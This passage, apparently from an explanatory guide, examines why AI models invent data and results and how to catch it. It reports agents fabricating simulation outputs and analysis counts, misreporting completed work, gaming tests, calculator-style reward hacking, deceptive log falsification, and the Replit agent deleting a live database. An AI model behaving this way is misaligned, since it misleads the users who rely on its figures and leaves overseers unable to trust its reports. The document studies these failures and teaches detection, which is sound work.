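A tool can also return something other than the data the user asked for. In the main part of his study, Gurram changed one detail of a model's first tool call after the model had written it. A request for London became a request for Manchester, one patient's number became another's, or a date moved by 180 days. The call was still valid, so the tool could return an ordinary result for the wrong record. The model could recover only by detecting the mismatch and calling the tool again.

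Models rarely recovered from an altered call. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of sessions, each pair using the same model and task, with and without the alteration. The error rate was 52.4% without it and 74.5% with it. In the sessions where the altered call ran cleanly, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and models failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had got right without the alteration.

In 286 pairs, the answer was right when the software left the model's call unchanged and wrong when the software altered it. In 157 of these, the model never repeated the call with the correct detail. It refused to answer in 39 and fabricated a result or an action in 27. So a model given the wrong record was more likely to use it than to report a problem. This error was partly excusable, because in nearly all of the 157 cases the model had written the call correctly and nothing indicated that the software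 had altered it.

In data analysis, the same thing happens when a program opens last year's delays.csv from a folder that holds both years. It prints a mean calculated from real deliveries in the wrong year, and the answer may contain no sign of the mistake. When Gurram's altered calls ran without error, the substituted detail, such as "Manchester", appeared in only 22.1% of the answers. A reader can find the error by comparing the question with the log, which contains both the request that ran and the record that came back.

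## Do models invent data when the tool is working?

A model that can run code can also use it to make up data. Its program can draw random numbers, compute a curve of the expected shape from a formula, or print values the model typed in, then save the result in a file with the right columns. The models in the previous section invented results because they had no tool or no data, but models have also done so with a working sandbox and everything they needed for the task, in several cases after their first attempt at the real work had failed.

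### How a failed load can end in random numbers

Programmers often tell a program what to do if one step fails, so that the failure does not stop everything else. In Python, the risky step goes under `try` and the alternative under `except`. Suppose the manager mentions that delays.csv lists five deliveries, and the model writes a program that looks for the file in the wrong folder:

```python
import numpy as np
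import pandas as pd

try:
    df = pd.read_csv("data/delays.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    np.random.seed(42)
    df = pd.DataFrame({"days_late": np.random.normal(10, 4, 5).round(1)})

print("n =", len(df))
print("mean =", round(df["days_late"].mean(), 1))
print("median =", df["days_late"].median())
```

Python does not find the file, so it runs the `except` block, which draws five numbers from a bell curve centred on 10. The software returns:

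```
n = 5
mean = 11.8
median = 12.0
```

The program correctly averaged the invented delays of 12.0, 9.4, 12.6, 16.1 and 9.1 days, and the result, 11.8, appears in the execution log. But the program never read the firm's data, so it did not calculate 11.8 from the real deliveries, which have a mean delay of 10 days and a median of 8.

The wrong column name in the first section produced an error message that the model could act on. Here the `except` block catches the error, so the problem is visible only in the code. The error field is empty, the return code is 0, and the output gives the model no reason to look for the file elsewhere.

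Running the program again does not help either. The line containing 42 sets the seed, the starting point for the random numbers, so the program draws the same five delays every time and prints 11.8 again. If someone moves delays.csv into the right folder, the same program prints the true mean of 10.0. A weekly report may also be correct for months, then start describing random numbers when a colleague renames the file, even though the code has not changed.

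Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would have stopped with an error naming the missing file. The fallback makes the program more reliable only in that it always finishes.

### Thirty physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents writing code that invents data. It tested whether AI agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 published papers from 11 subfields of physics, including nuclear physics, plasma physics and quantum optics. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the papers. Physicists first reproduced each paper themselves, so they knew the task was possible and what the results should be. They chose only calculations that a sandbox could finish within a few hours.

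Each agent received the full paper and a list of the outputs to produce. It had to write the simulation from scratch, run it and save the results as CSV files. The instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs. The software copied the physicists' results into the sandbox only after the agent had finished, so the agent could not read them. A second AI agent then compared the first agent's files with the physicists' results and checked whether a calculation had really produced those files.

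The overall score is a weighted sum of four scores:

overall = 0.05 × methodology + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data accuracy + 0.05 × completeness

Methodology measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and code measures whether its program implemented them faithfully. Data accuracy measures how close its numbers were to the reference results, and completeness measures whether it delivered every file. An agent that described the method perfectly and delivered every file, but scored zero on code and data accuracy, would score 10% overall.

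Each agent attempted every task three times, and the scores are averages. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenCode is an agent program that can run models from different companies.

| Agent and model | Methodology | Code | Data accuracy | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 28.5% |
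| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 61.9% | 22.0% | 11.4% | 80.6% | 20.6% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2% | 19.3% | 8.9% | 84.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 55.6% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 50.5% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 67.0% | 17.9% |

The best agent scored 34%, and 8.5 of those points came from describing the method and delivering the files. It scored 92% for completeness but 21% for data accuracy, so checking that the files were there would not have shown how inaccurate the data was. No agent reproduced any paper from end to end, which would have required more than 90% on all four measures. Stronger models have appeared since March 2026, so these scores may understate what agents can do now.

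Many of the wrong numbers came from real calculations with mistakes in them, so the low accuracy is not a measure of fabrication. Qiu and colleagues describe errors in turning formulas into code as the most common failure. In one nuclear-physics task, the agent ran a real calculation but solved a simpler equation than the one in the paper. The overall binding energies were reasonably good, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 MeV.

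In what Qiu and colleagues call data fabrication, the agent writes a plausible simulation that crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent writes a second program that fills the CSV files using a simplified formula, hard-coded values or a curve fitted by hand. The files have the required names, columns and number format, so it would be hard to tell without reading the code that the simulation had not produced them.

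Using a simplified formula in place of a simulation is a borderline case. Physicists often use approximations, and an agent that labelled its file as one would have failed to complete the task, but honestly. The agent fabricates data when it presents the file as the output of the simulation it was asked to run.

Qiu and colleagues observed this pattern in "several tasks", but they don't give a rate or say which agents showed it most. Six configurations attempting 30 tasks three times each could have produced as many as 540 runs, and "several tasks" could mean a handful of those runs or several dozen. They also report that fabrication went along with very low data accuracy, which is to be expected, because an agent tends to fabricate when its simulation has failed, and the invented numbers then score badly.

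The count might also miss some cases. The agents had the published papers, including the figures, so an agent could have fitted a curve to a printed graph and come close to the right values without simulating anything. Only the code check could catch that. An AI agent did the checking, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how often it agreed with a physicist.

### A simulation replaced by a curve

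Their main example is a task about the density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), a method for calculating the behaviour of chains of quantum particles. In the simplest chain, each particle has a spin that can point up or down. A chain of 10 spins has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and a full description needs a number for each. Storing those numbers at 8 bytes each takes about 8.6 GB for 30 spins and about 8,800 GB for 40. PRBench's sandboxes had between 2 and 8 GB of memory, depending on the task.

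DMRG avoids the problem by keeping only the states that matter most. The program starts with a short chain, finds its lowest-energy state and divides the chain into two blocks. It then calculates a table called the reduced density matrix, which gives a weight to each possible state of a block. If four states have weights of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the program can drop the last two and keep 97% of the total weight. The program then adds particles and repeats the procedure until the chain reaches its full length.

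This first stage, the warmup, gives only a rough answer. The program chose which states to keep when the chain was still short, so it now moves the dividing point back and forth along the full chain and chooses the states again at each position. These passes, called sweeps, continue until the result stops changing.

The agent wrote a program that seemed to include all of this, but the part labelled as sweeps only repeated the warmup. The programs that produced the data for the figures did not use the simulation. They calculated exponential decay curves, which fall by the same proportion with every step along the chain, from decay constants the agent had typed in.

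A decay curve is a sensible guess, since some properties of these chains do fade with distance from the end. But a small change in the constant changes the values greatly at long distances. Suppose the true curve is e^(−x/6), where x is the distance in particles, and the agent types 3 instead of 6. At a distance of 30, the true value is about 0.0067 and the invented one is about 0.000045, nearly 150 times too small. On an ordinary graph, both curves start at 1 and fall smoothly towards zero. In the DMRG task, the invented data differed from the true results by several orders of magnitude in some of the main figures.

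An execution log would show that these programs ran and saved their files, and the decay formula would be correct. A reader would have to notice that the program that saved the data never used the simulation's results. The agent's written analysis would not help, because agents often described the method correctly on this task and scored well for it.

Some agents abandoned DMRG for a brute-force calculation over every possible arrangement. This also departed from the instructions, and it becomes impossible for longer chains, but it does calculate the results for short chains from the physics. The decay curves were based only on the agent's expectation of what the graph should look like.

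### Ten sessions with 2,000 news articles

An agent with a working tool can also write a suitable program but not run it, then report results as if it had. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025, *VIDEE*) observed this in ten sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the agent 2,000 news articles and asked it to write and run code, save its intermediate results and produce a readable report.

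Four sessions each involved a single task, such as finding the most-mentioned people. The other six needed several steps in sequence. Three of these involved finding the major people and organisations in the articles and analysing the sentiment of the sentences about them, and the other three involved analysing media bias.

The agent did fairly well on the simpler tasks, but in three of the six multi-step sessions it never ran its code and presented findings as if it had. One status report listed 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. The agent had invented both counts, even though a few lines of Python could have counted the names.

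The session with the invented counts received the highest average rating of the six, 7.7 out of 10. Lee and colleagues scored each session by hand on several criteria, including whether the code was correct and the report was readable. They did not count this session as a success, and they say the scores were only meant to track variation. Still, a well-written report and a reasonable program can raise the average even when the findings are made up.

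The same request went wrong differently in another session. The agent ran its code, but it first joined all 2,000 articles into one text and cut that text off at a million characters. Only 500 to 700 articles were left, and no error message appeared. Any mention counts from that session would have been real but too low. In the agent's report, this error would be hard to tell from fabrication, since both produce a plausible list of names and numbers.

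In a third case, the agent hard-coded values without inventing a result. When asked how news sources differed in their priorities, it assumed a list of topics, typed in keywords for each and counted how often those keywords appeared in the articles. This was a poor method because the agent had not found the topics in the articles. But the counts came from the articles, so a hard-coded value is not always a sign of fabrication. It matters whether the program uses the value to examine the data or prints it in place of a result.

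Three sessions out of six is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the sessions were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, but they repeated only two requests, so they were not fully independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old. Lee and colleagues had some interest in finding faults because they were developing a system that gives people more control over such agents, but they published the agent's responses with their own reports on each session.

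### Replit's fictional people

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent over a week building an application with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the program and managed its database. The case became famous because the agent deleted the live database, but Lemkin also accused it of inventing data.

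The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent kept hiding faults by creating fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about the result of a software test. He also said in a video that it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. He said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

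The agent was inventing people days before the deletion, so the order of events does not support the idea that it invented them to hide the deletion. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had produced fake reports, invented people and started to overwrite real database entries with fake ones. It had also written a fake algorithm that made the application appear to work. The deletion came on the eighth day and destroyed records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The Register does not say when the agent created the 4,000 records, so they could date from before or after the deletion.

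The evidence for the deletion is stronger than the evidence for the invented data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards he announced include separating test databases from live ones, improving the recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent only plans. None of these is aimed at fake data. The public evidence for the fake data is Lemkin's own posts and video, and nobody has published an execution log showing what the agent ran and when.

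The agent's explanations are even weaker evidence. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, it said that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* says only that these appear to be screenshots of his chat. Even if they are genuine, the explanation may not describe what caused the deletion, because a model writes explanations of its behaviour in the same way as any other text. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, a later article on Lemkin's site, gives what it calls the exact message, but the wording differs from that in the July reports.

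The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then did. He thought it had either made this up or not known about the recovery feature. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which would fit the second explanation. Missing information can therefore explain a false statement about a tool, but it can't explain 4,000 detailed records of people who don't exist.

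Lemkin believes that such behaviour follows a pattern. In a podcast summary published by SaaStr, he says that Claude, the model he blames for the agent's behaviour, tries to do what a user asks the first time, starts to cheat the second time and makes things up the third. This is an impression from one project, not a count. It resembles what Qiu and colleagues saw, since their agents also invented data after a genuine attempt had failed.

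Invented records can stay in a database after the session that created them and mislead later analyses. Suppose a table contains 1,200 real executives and 4,000 fictional ones, and an analyst later asks another model for their average age. The second model runs a correct program on every row and reports the output accurately. Its log contains no hard-coded values or random numbers, yet 77% of the people in the average do not exist. The analyst could find the fictional executives only by checking the earlier session's log or comparing the table with an outside list of executives.

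### Disclosed and undisclosed placeholders

Made-up data is not always fabrication. The 200 deliveries in the first section, for example, were made up on request. Programmers call such data placeholders, and according to SaaStr's guide, beginners should expect fake data in most features of a quick prototype.

The random delays from the start of this section could be a placeholder or a fabrication, depending on what the model tells the manager. If it writes "The deliveries were 11.8 days late on average", it presents random numbers as the firm's results. With the same code and output, it could instead disclose the placeholder by writing, "I could not find delays.csv. I tested the program on five random values, so the average of 11.8 days is not based on your deliveries."

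Disclosure has to reach the person who will use the figure. Models often put a comment such as `# sample data for testing` next to a fallback, but a manager who reads only the reply won't see it. A warning printed by the program is slightly better because it enters the model's context along with the output, though the model still has to include it in the reply.

The wording of a disclosure can also mislead. "Sample data" may mean real records or invented examples, and "simulated results" could come from a physics simulation or a random number generator. A manager who reads that the analysis "uses sample data" might reasonably think that the model looked at some of the deliveries. A clear disclosure states that the model made up the values and has not analysed the real file.

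Even a clear label can get lost as work continues. If the manager asks for a slide based on the earlier reply, the model may copy the 11.8 and leave out the warning. The figure then becomes a fabrication, although the first reply was honest. The same can happen with files, since a CSV column called "days_late" looks the same whether its values are real or random, unless the file's name or another column marks them as random.

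Lee and colleagues saw something similar in one session. While a long analysis ran in the background, the agent did extra work, including a demonstration script that processed only 50 of the 2,000 articles. The additional text eventually exceeded the agent's context window. The agent then used the demonstration's output in place of the full analysis and declared the task complete.

The 50 articles were real, so the demonstration's output was not invented, but the claim that it covered the whole collection was false. Fifty articles may also give a poor estimate for the full collection. If 5 of them mentioned a particular politician, the share would be 10%, but the share in the full collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, even if the agent had picked the 50 at random. A demonstration script may instead take the first 50 articles in the file, which could make the estimate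 less reliable.

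## Why do models invent results instead of reporting failure?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model whose program has crashed sometimes makes up a result instead of reporting the failure, and more than one may be right. For example, imitation of human writing could explain where the invented figures come from, while the rewards in training could explain why the behavior persists. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than data analysis.

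### Text in which output follows code

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text, including tutorials, forum answers and saved notebooks in which a program's output appears directly below the code. When the model continues such text after the last line of code, the most likely next words look like output, whether or not anything has run. People who wrote "I ran this on my laptop" usually had, but the sentence is false when a model repeats it, as o3 did in Transluce's tests. Failed analyses are probably rarer in the training text than successful ones, because people seldom publish them.

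Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a high enough probability. For a question with many plausible wrong answers, the two error rates are related roughly as follows:

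error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are about right on average, which Kalai and colleagues argue is normal after pretraining.

The mean of delays.csv is a more extreme case, because it appears nowhere in the training text. A model that has not opened the file has no basis for choosing between 10.0, 9.6 and 11.3, so it is wrong about 50% of the time when it judges whether a given figure is correct. Its error rate when it writes a figure itself is therefore close to 100%. It could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, where that answer is rare.

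Later training changes the behaviour a great deal, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation. For example, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers about missing charts far less often than o3, although both learned from human text.

### Raters who cannot see what ran

After pretraining, companies train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Suppose a rater compares two replies about the late deliveries. One says the model ran the analysis in Python and found a mean of 9.6 days, and the other says it could not open the file. The first reply looks more useful, and the rater cannot check it without the execution log.

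According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. People also miss invented results, as Gurram's markers did in eight sessions where no tool had run. But these findings don't show what raters at any particular company saw or preferred.

The hypothesis also does not explain Transluce's finding that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. A rater without the log cannot check such a claim from either kind of model, so something else must account for the difference.

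### What an invented result earns

Training can reward a model more for inventing a result than for admitting failure if the grader misses enough inventions. Suppose a model cannot do a task, and admitting this earns 0 points. An invented result earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader accepts 60% of invented results, inventing one earns 0.6 points on average. If the model instead loses 1 point for each invention the grader catches, the average falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Inventing a result still scores higher on average unless admitting failure earns at least 0.2 points.

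More generally, if the grader accepts an invented result with probability p and gives it 1 point, but deducts c points when it catches the invention, the expected score for inventing is p − (1 − p)c. Admitting failure is the better choice only if it scores higher than this.

| Cost of a caught invention | Expected score if the grader accepts 60% | Expected score if the grader accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|
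| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

A heavier penalty for inventing results has little effect when the grader rarely catches them. If an accepted result earns one point, an admission of failure earns none, and an invented result is accepted with probability p, the penalty for being caught must exceed p / (1 − p) points before invention scores worse on average than admitting failure. That threshold is 1.5 points when p is 60% and 19 points when p is 95%.

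Kalai and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to tests of knowledge, and prove that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

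For a test question, p is the chance that the answer is right, but for an invented result it is the chance that the grader accepts it, which can be much higher. A grader that has the correct mean would reject almost any invented mean, but a grader that checks only whether the report is complete might accept nearly all of them.

Training strengthens whatever scores well, even if the model hasn't worked out why it does. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose nine of ten attempts at an impossible task admit failure and score 0, while one invents a result and scores 1. The average is 0.1, so training makes the invented result more likely and the admissions less likely. If all ten had admitted failure, their scores would have been equal and the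 model would have learned nothing from that task. Inventing results can therefore start as a rare behaviour and become a habit if graders keep accepting the inventions.

Kalai and colleagues did not test whether scoring benchmarks differently would change how models behave. The best experimental support for the incentive argument comes from OpenAI, which rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure during training. The model gave far fewer deceptive replies than o3. This suggests that rewards can reduce invention, although other differences between the two models may have contributed. It does not prove that rewards caused the problem.

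### Reasoning training and missing tools

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final result, not how it got there. Companies use it to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training makes models more likely to invent tools.

They wrote two sets of requests, covering 296 tools, that a model could not answer without the right tool. The model had no tools in the first test and only an irrelevant one in the second, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model marked the replies, counting a reply as a hallucination if the tested model made up a tool or, in the second test, tried to use the irrelevant one.

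Yin and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that required tools. One copy had to write out its reasoning before it called a tool, and the other did not. The training data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

| Version of the model | Hallucination rate with no tools | Hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
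| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

With no tools available, the hallucination rate rose by 6.6 percentage points in the copy that didn't reason and by 55.4 in the one that did. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning in general is. But the copy that reasoned also learned much more from training (its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06), so part of the gap may reflect how strongly each copy had learned to use tools.

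The copy that reasoned had not simply become worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following benchmarks fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In the first test, the user asked for a tool by name, which implied that it existed. In the second, a model that tried to use a calculator for a weather question made a poor choice but did not necessarily fabricate anything.

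Transluce suggests that models make false claims because they trained with a tool and then had to work without it. In training, a model with Python may often write "I ran the code" truthfully, and it may keep writing it after a developer removes the tool. The rise from 34.8% to 90.2% in the experiment fits this explanation. But when Yin and colleagues instead trained the original model on grade-school maths problems, with no tools involved, its hallucination rates also rose on both tests. The agents in PRBench had a working sandbox and still fabricated data, so a missing tool cannot explain every case.

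Yin and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after the maths training to see what had changed. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. The training had therefore disturbed how the model processed requests it had not been trained on. Yin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this change caused the hallucinations.

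Written reasoning, which users can turn on or off in the Qwen3 models, sometimes makes little difference. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated tools in 4.1% of requests with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, turning reasoning on raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

### GPT-5.1's calculator calls

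A model can also run a tool but give a false impression of what the tool did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Suppose a manager asks how the firm's delays compare with the industry average. A model could use the browser tool to calculate 50 / 5 and then present an industry figure as if it had looked it up. The log would contain a successful browser call, but the call would not support the figure.

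The OpenAI researchers call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that earns reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. On this account, GPT-5.1 made the calls because training had rewarded similar ones, even though they did not provide the research that a search should. Classifying it this way does not show which part of the reward was at fault.

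In its GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests how the model might benefit from it. A web search returns pages that the model may have to cite, while a calculation returns only a number. If a grader gave credit for using the browser and marked down bad citations, a calculator call could earn the credit without risking the penalty. A rule meant to encourage research could then reward the appearance of research, though this is only a guess about the grader.

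Later models still did this occasionally. Williams and colleagues estimate that it occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Other false claims about work were more common:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting whether work was complete | 256 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 322 |

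OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite the replies in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The rate of false claims about tools was 198 per 100,000, close to the 207 OpenAI measured in real use. Because the conversations were the same, most of the threefold rise in these claims probably came from a difference between the models rather than from what users were asking. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated tools did not always behave like the real ones, and the method badly underestimated calculator hacking.

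An automatic grader produced all these rates. They exclude conversations with attached files and all use through the developer interface or ChatGPT Enterprise, so they cover little of the data analysis that people do with these models.

### Reasoning that is missing from later turns

Transluce also pointed out that when a user sends another message, o-series models receive the earlier conversation but not their reasoning from previous turns.

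Suppose the manager pastes in the five delays, and the model works out in its reasoning that they add up to 50 and 50 / 5 is 10. It replies, "The mean delay is 10 days." The manager then asks whether it used Python. The model's context contains the delays, the answer and the new question, but no record of how it got the answer. The honest reply is that it can't tell. If it says it ran a short script, it has invented the method, even though the answer is correct.

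This could help explain why reasoning models made more false claims than GPT models in Transluce's tests, since the GPT models had no hidden reasoning that could be removed. It also fits o3's claim to have "re-verified" a number after the user questioned it. But it cannot explain a false claim in the first reply, because no reasoning has been removed at that point. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.2's answers about missing images, because the model could have detected that an image was missing without access to any earlier work.

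### Instructions in a long task

As an agent works, its context fills with code, output and error messages. An early instruction, such as "never make up data", may lose influence or disappear when software shortens the context. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in the session where a demonstration's output replaced the full analysis. There is little direct evidence on how often agents fabricate data because an instruction has lost influence or disappeared.

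The closest evidence comes from *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study of whether coding agents delivered what they were asked for. GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, was asked to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions required a library of reusable parts and ruled out a single self-contained demo. The study used 222 tests to check the table's behaviour through a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

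In six runs, the agents could not see or run the tests. They delivered a real library every time, but these libraries passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. In the other twelve runs, agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed. They did so in eleven runs, all of which passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those eleven, the demo handled at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, without using the library. Sometimes the library had its own version of the function, which the demo ignored. Disabling those unused versions did not change the test results.

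In one run, GPT-5.5 put the whole table into a single file of 1,758 lines and created no library. It then reported that it had built standalone table components. The table worked and the test score was real, but the agent had not delivered the components it reported.

The instruction to build a library was in the task file in all 18 runs, and the agents followed it whenever they did not use the tests. This suggests that pursuing the test score led agents to disregard the instruction, although run length may also have mattered, since the one agent that ignored the available tests also had a short run. In some runs, the instructions said that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in the two of these runs where it used the tests, while Claude did not bypass it in any of its three.

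The same thing could happen in data analysis when an agent can easily check that a file has the right columns but can't easily check that a real calculation produced the values. PRBench's agents scored much higher for delivering the right files than for data accuracy. But Ma and colleagues studied only two agents, in software development, and did not test whether training caused the behaviour.

### Is it lying?

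Mowshowitz collected users' complaints about o3 in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (April 2025). One user wanted to find oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check what a café served. Mowshowitz calls this lying, but some commenters on his post disagreed.

Lying usually means saying something one believes is false to make someone else believe it. Confabulation, a term from the study of memory disorders, means filling a gap with an invented account without intending to deceive. Whether an invented result is a lie therefore depends on what the model represents as true when it writes the result and why it does so.

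o3 has claimed to have spent a weekend reading a document. One commenter concluded that it was improvising a human character from limited information, because nobody would believe the claim, o3 had nothing to gain if someone did, and a person who had done the same task might truthfully say the same thing. Another replied that outcome-based training could produce such claims if automatic graders had rewarded them. Both explanations could be right, because a model may learn a phrase from human writing and then use it more often when a grader rewards it.

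The argument that models are improvising is weaker when they invent data. A manager could easily believe that the mean delay was 9.6 days, and the figure makes an unfinished analysis look complete. An invented mean could therefore have earned reward in training when an absurd claim might not have, though this does not prove intent.

Stronger evidence of lying would have to come from inside the model. Researchers would need to find a signal that marks the result as false, show that it is active while the model writes the result, and show that changing the signal changes what the model writes. It is not enough for the model to admit, when asked later, that it invented the result. As another commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out, a model may have knowledge that it does not use when it writes its first answer.

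Current evidence of this kind is weak. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of their maths-trained model to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones. The best were right a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the hidden states differ between the two kinds of reply, and the model might not be representing the hallucinated ones as false.

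Reasoning traces can provide more direct evidence. Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported that o3 wrote in its visible reasoning on a hard puzzle that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user, and then did so. If that trace is accurate, "lying" is a reasonable word for what o3 did, though it remains open whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. But this is a single report on social media, and it does not show how common such plans are.

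Models can also deceive more often when their goals are worded more strongly. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5's rate of deception in a test of log falsification rose from 3.4% with a weakly worded goal to 21% with a strongly worded one. This increase is easier to explain if some of the deception serves the goal than if all of it comes from gaps in memory.

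A reasoning trace is not a complete record of why a model gave an answer. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4's reasoning appeared to use a hint that had no visible effect on its answer, and OpenAI could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. But GPT-5.4 seems to have little ability to disguise its reasoning on request. When OpenAI told it to control some feature of its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long. A trace that records a plan to deceive is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of such a plan does not show that the model was honest.

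Some inventions look more like bluffing than lying. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which suggests that it was guessing rather than hiding a date it knew. The researchers compare this to a student who writes a plausible exam answer with little confidence in it. The student presents a guess as knowledge, but doesn't know that it is false.

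A model that writes a mean without opening delays.csv may be bluffing, since it has no correct mean to conceal. If it also writes "I calculated this in Python", it is making a separate claim about its own actions. When an error message in the context shows that the program failed, the model has the information it needs to avoid that claim, so confabulation is a less convincing explanation. However, the model may not have used that information when it wrote the reply.

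Ma and colleagues also leave open whether their coding agents acted deliberately. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to implement only what the tests could observe, which suggests that it was deliberately working towards the score. But agents that described nonexistent libraries may not have noticed that their reports differed from what they had built.

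## How can invented results be caught and prevented?

The strongest check on an analysis is to compare the written answer with the execution log. The reader first confirms that code ran on the right file, then traces every figure in the answer to the code's output.

### From the answer back to the file

A reader can check the answer "The five deliveries were 10 days late on average, with a median of 8 days" by opening the log and finding the line that loads the file, here `pd.read_csv("delays.csv")`. The path should lead to the uploaded file, not to last year's copy in another folder. An `except` block or a call to `np.random` nearby is a warning sign, because the program may have averaged random numbers. The reader then finds the line that printed "mean = 10.0" and checks that it calculates the mean from the loaded data instead of printing a typed-in number. The number of deliveries and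 the median can be checked the same way.

A reader checking a figure against a long log of code output has to confirm that the matching number describes the same thing, because an invented number can appear in the log by chance. If the outputs contain 60 of the 90 two-digit whole numbers, an invented two-digit number picked at random has a 67% chance of appearing somewhere in the log. Some correct figures will not appear because they were calculated from numbers in the log, such as the 2-day gap between the mean and the median, and the reader has to redo the arithmetic for those.

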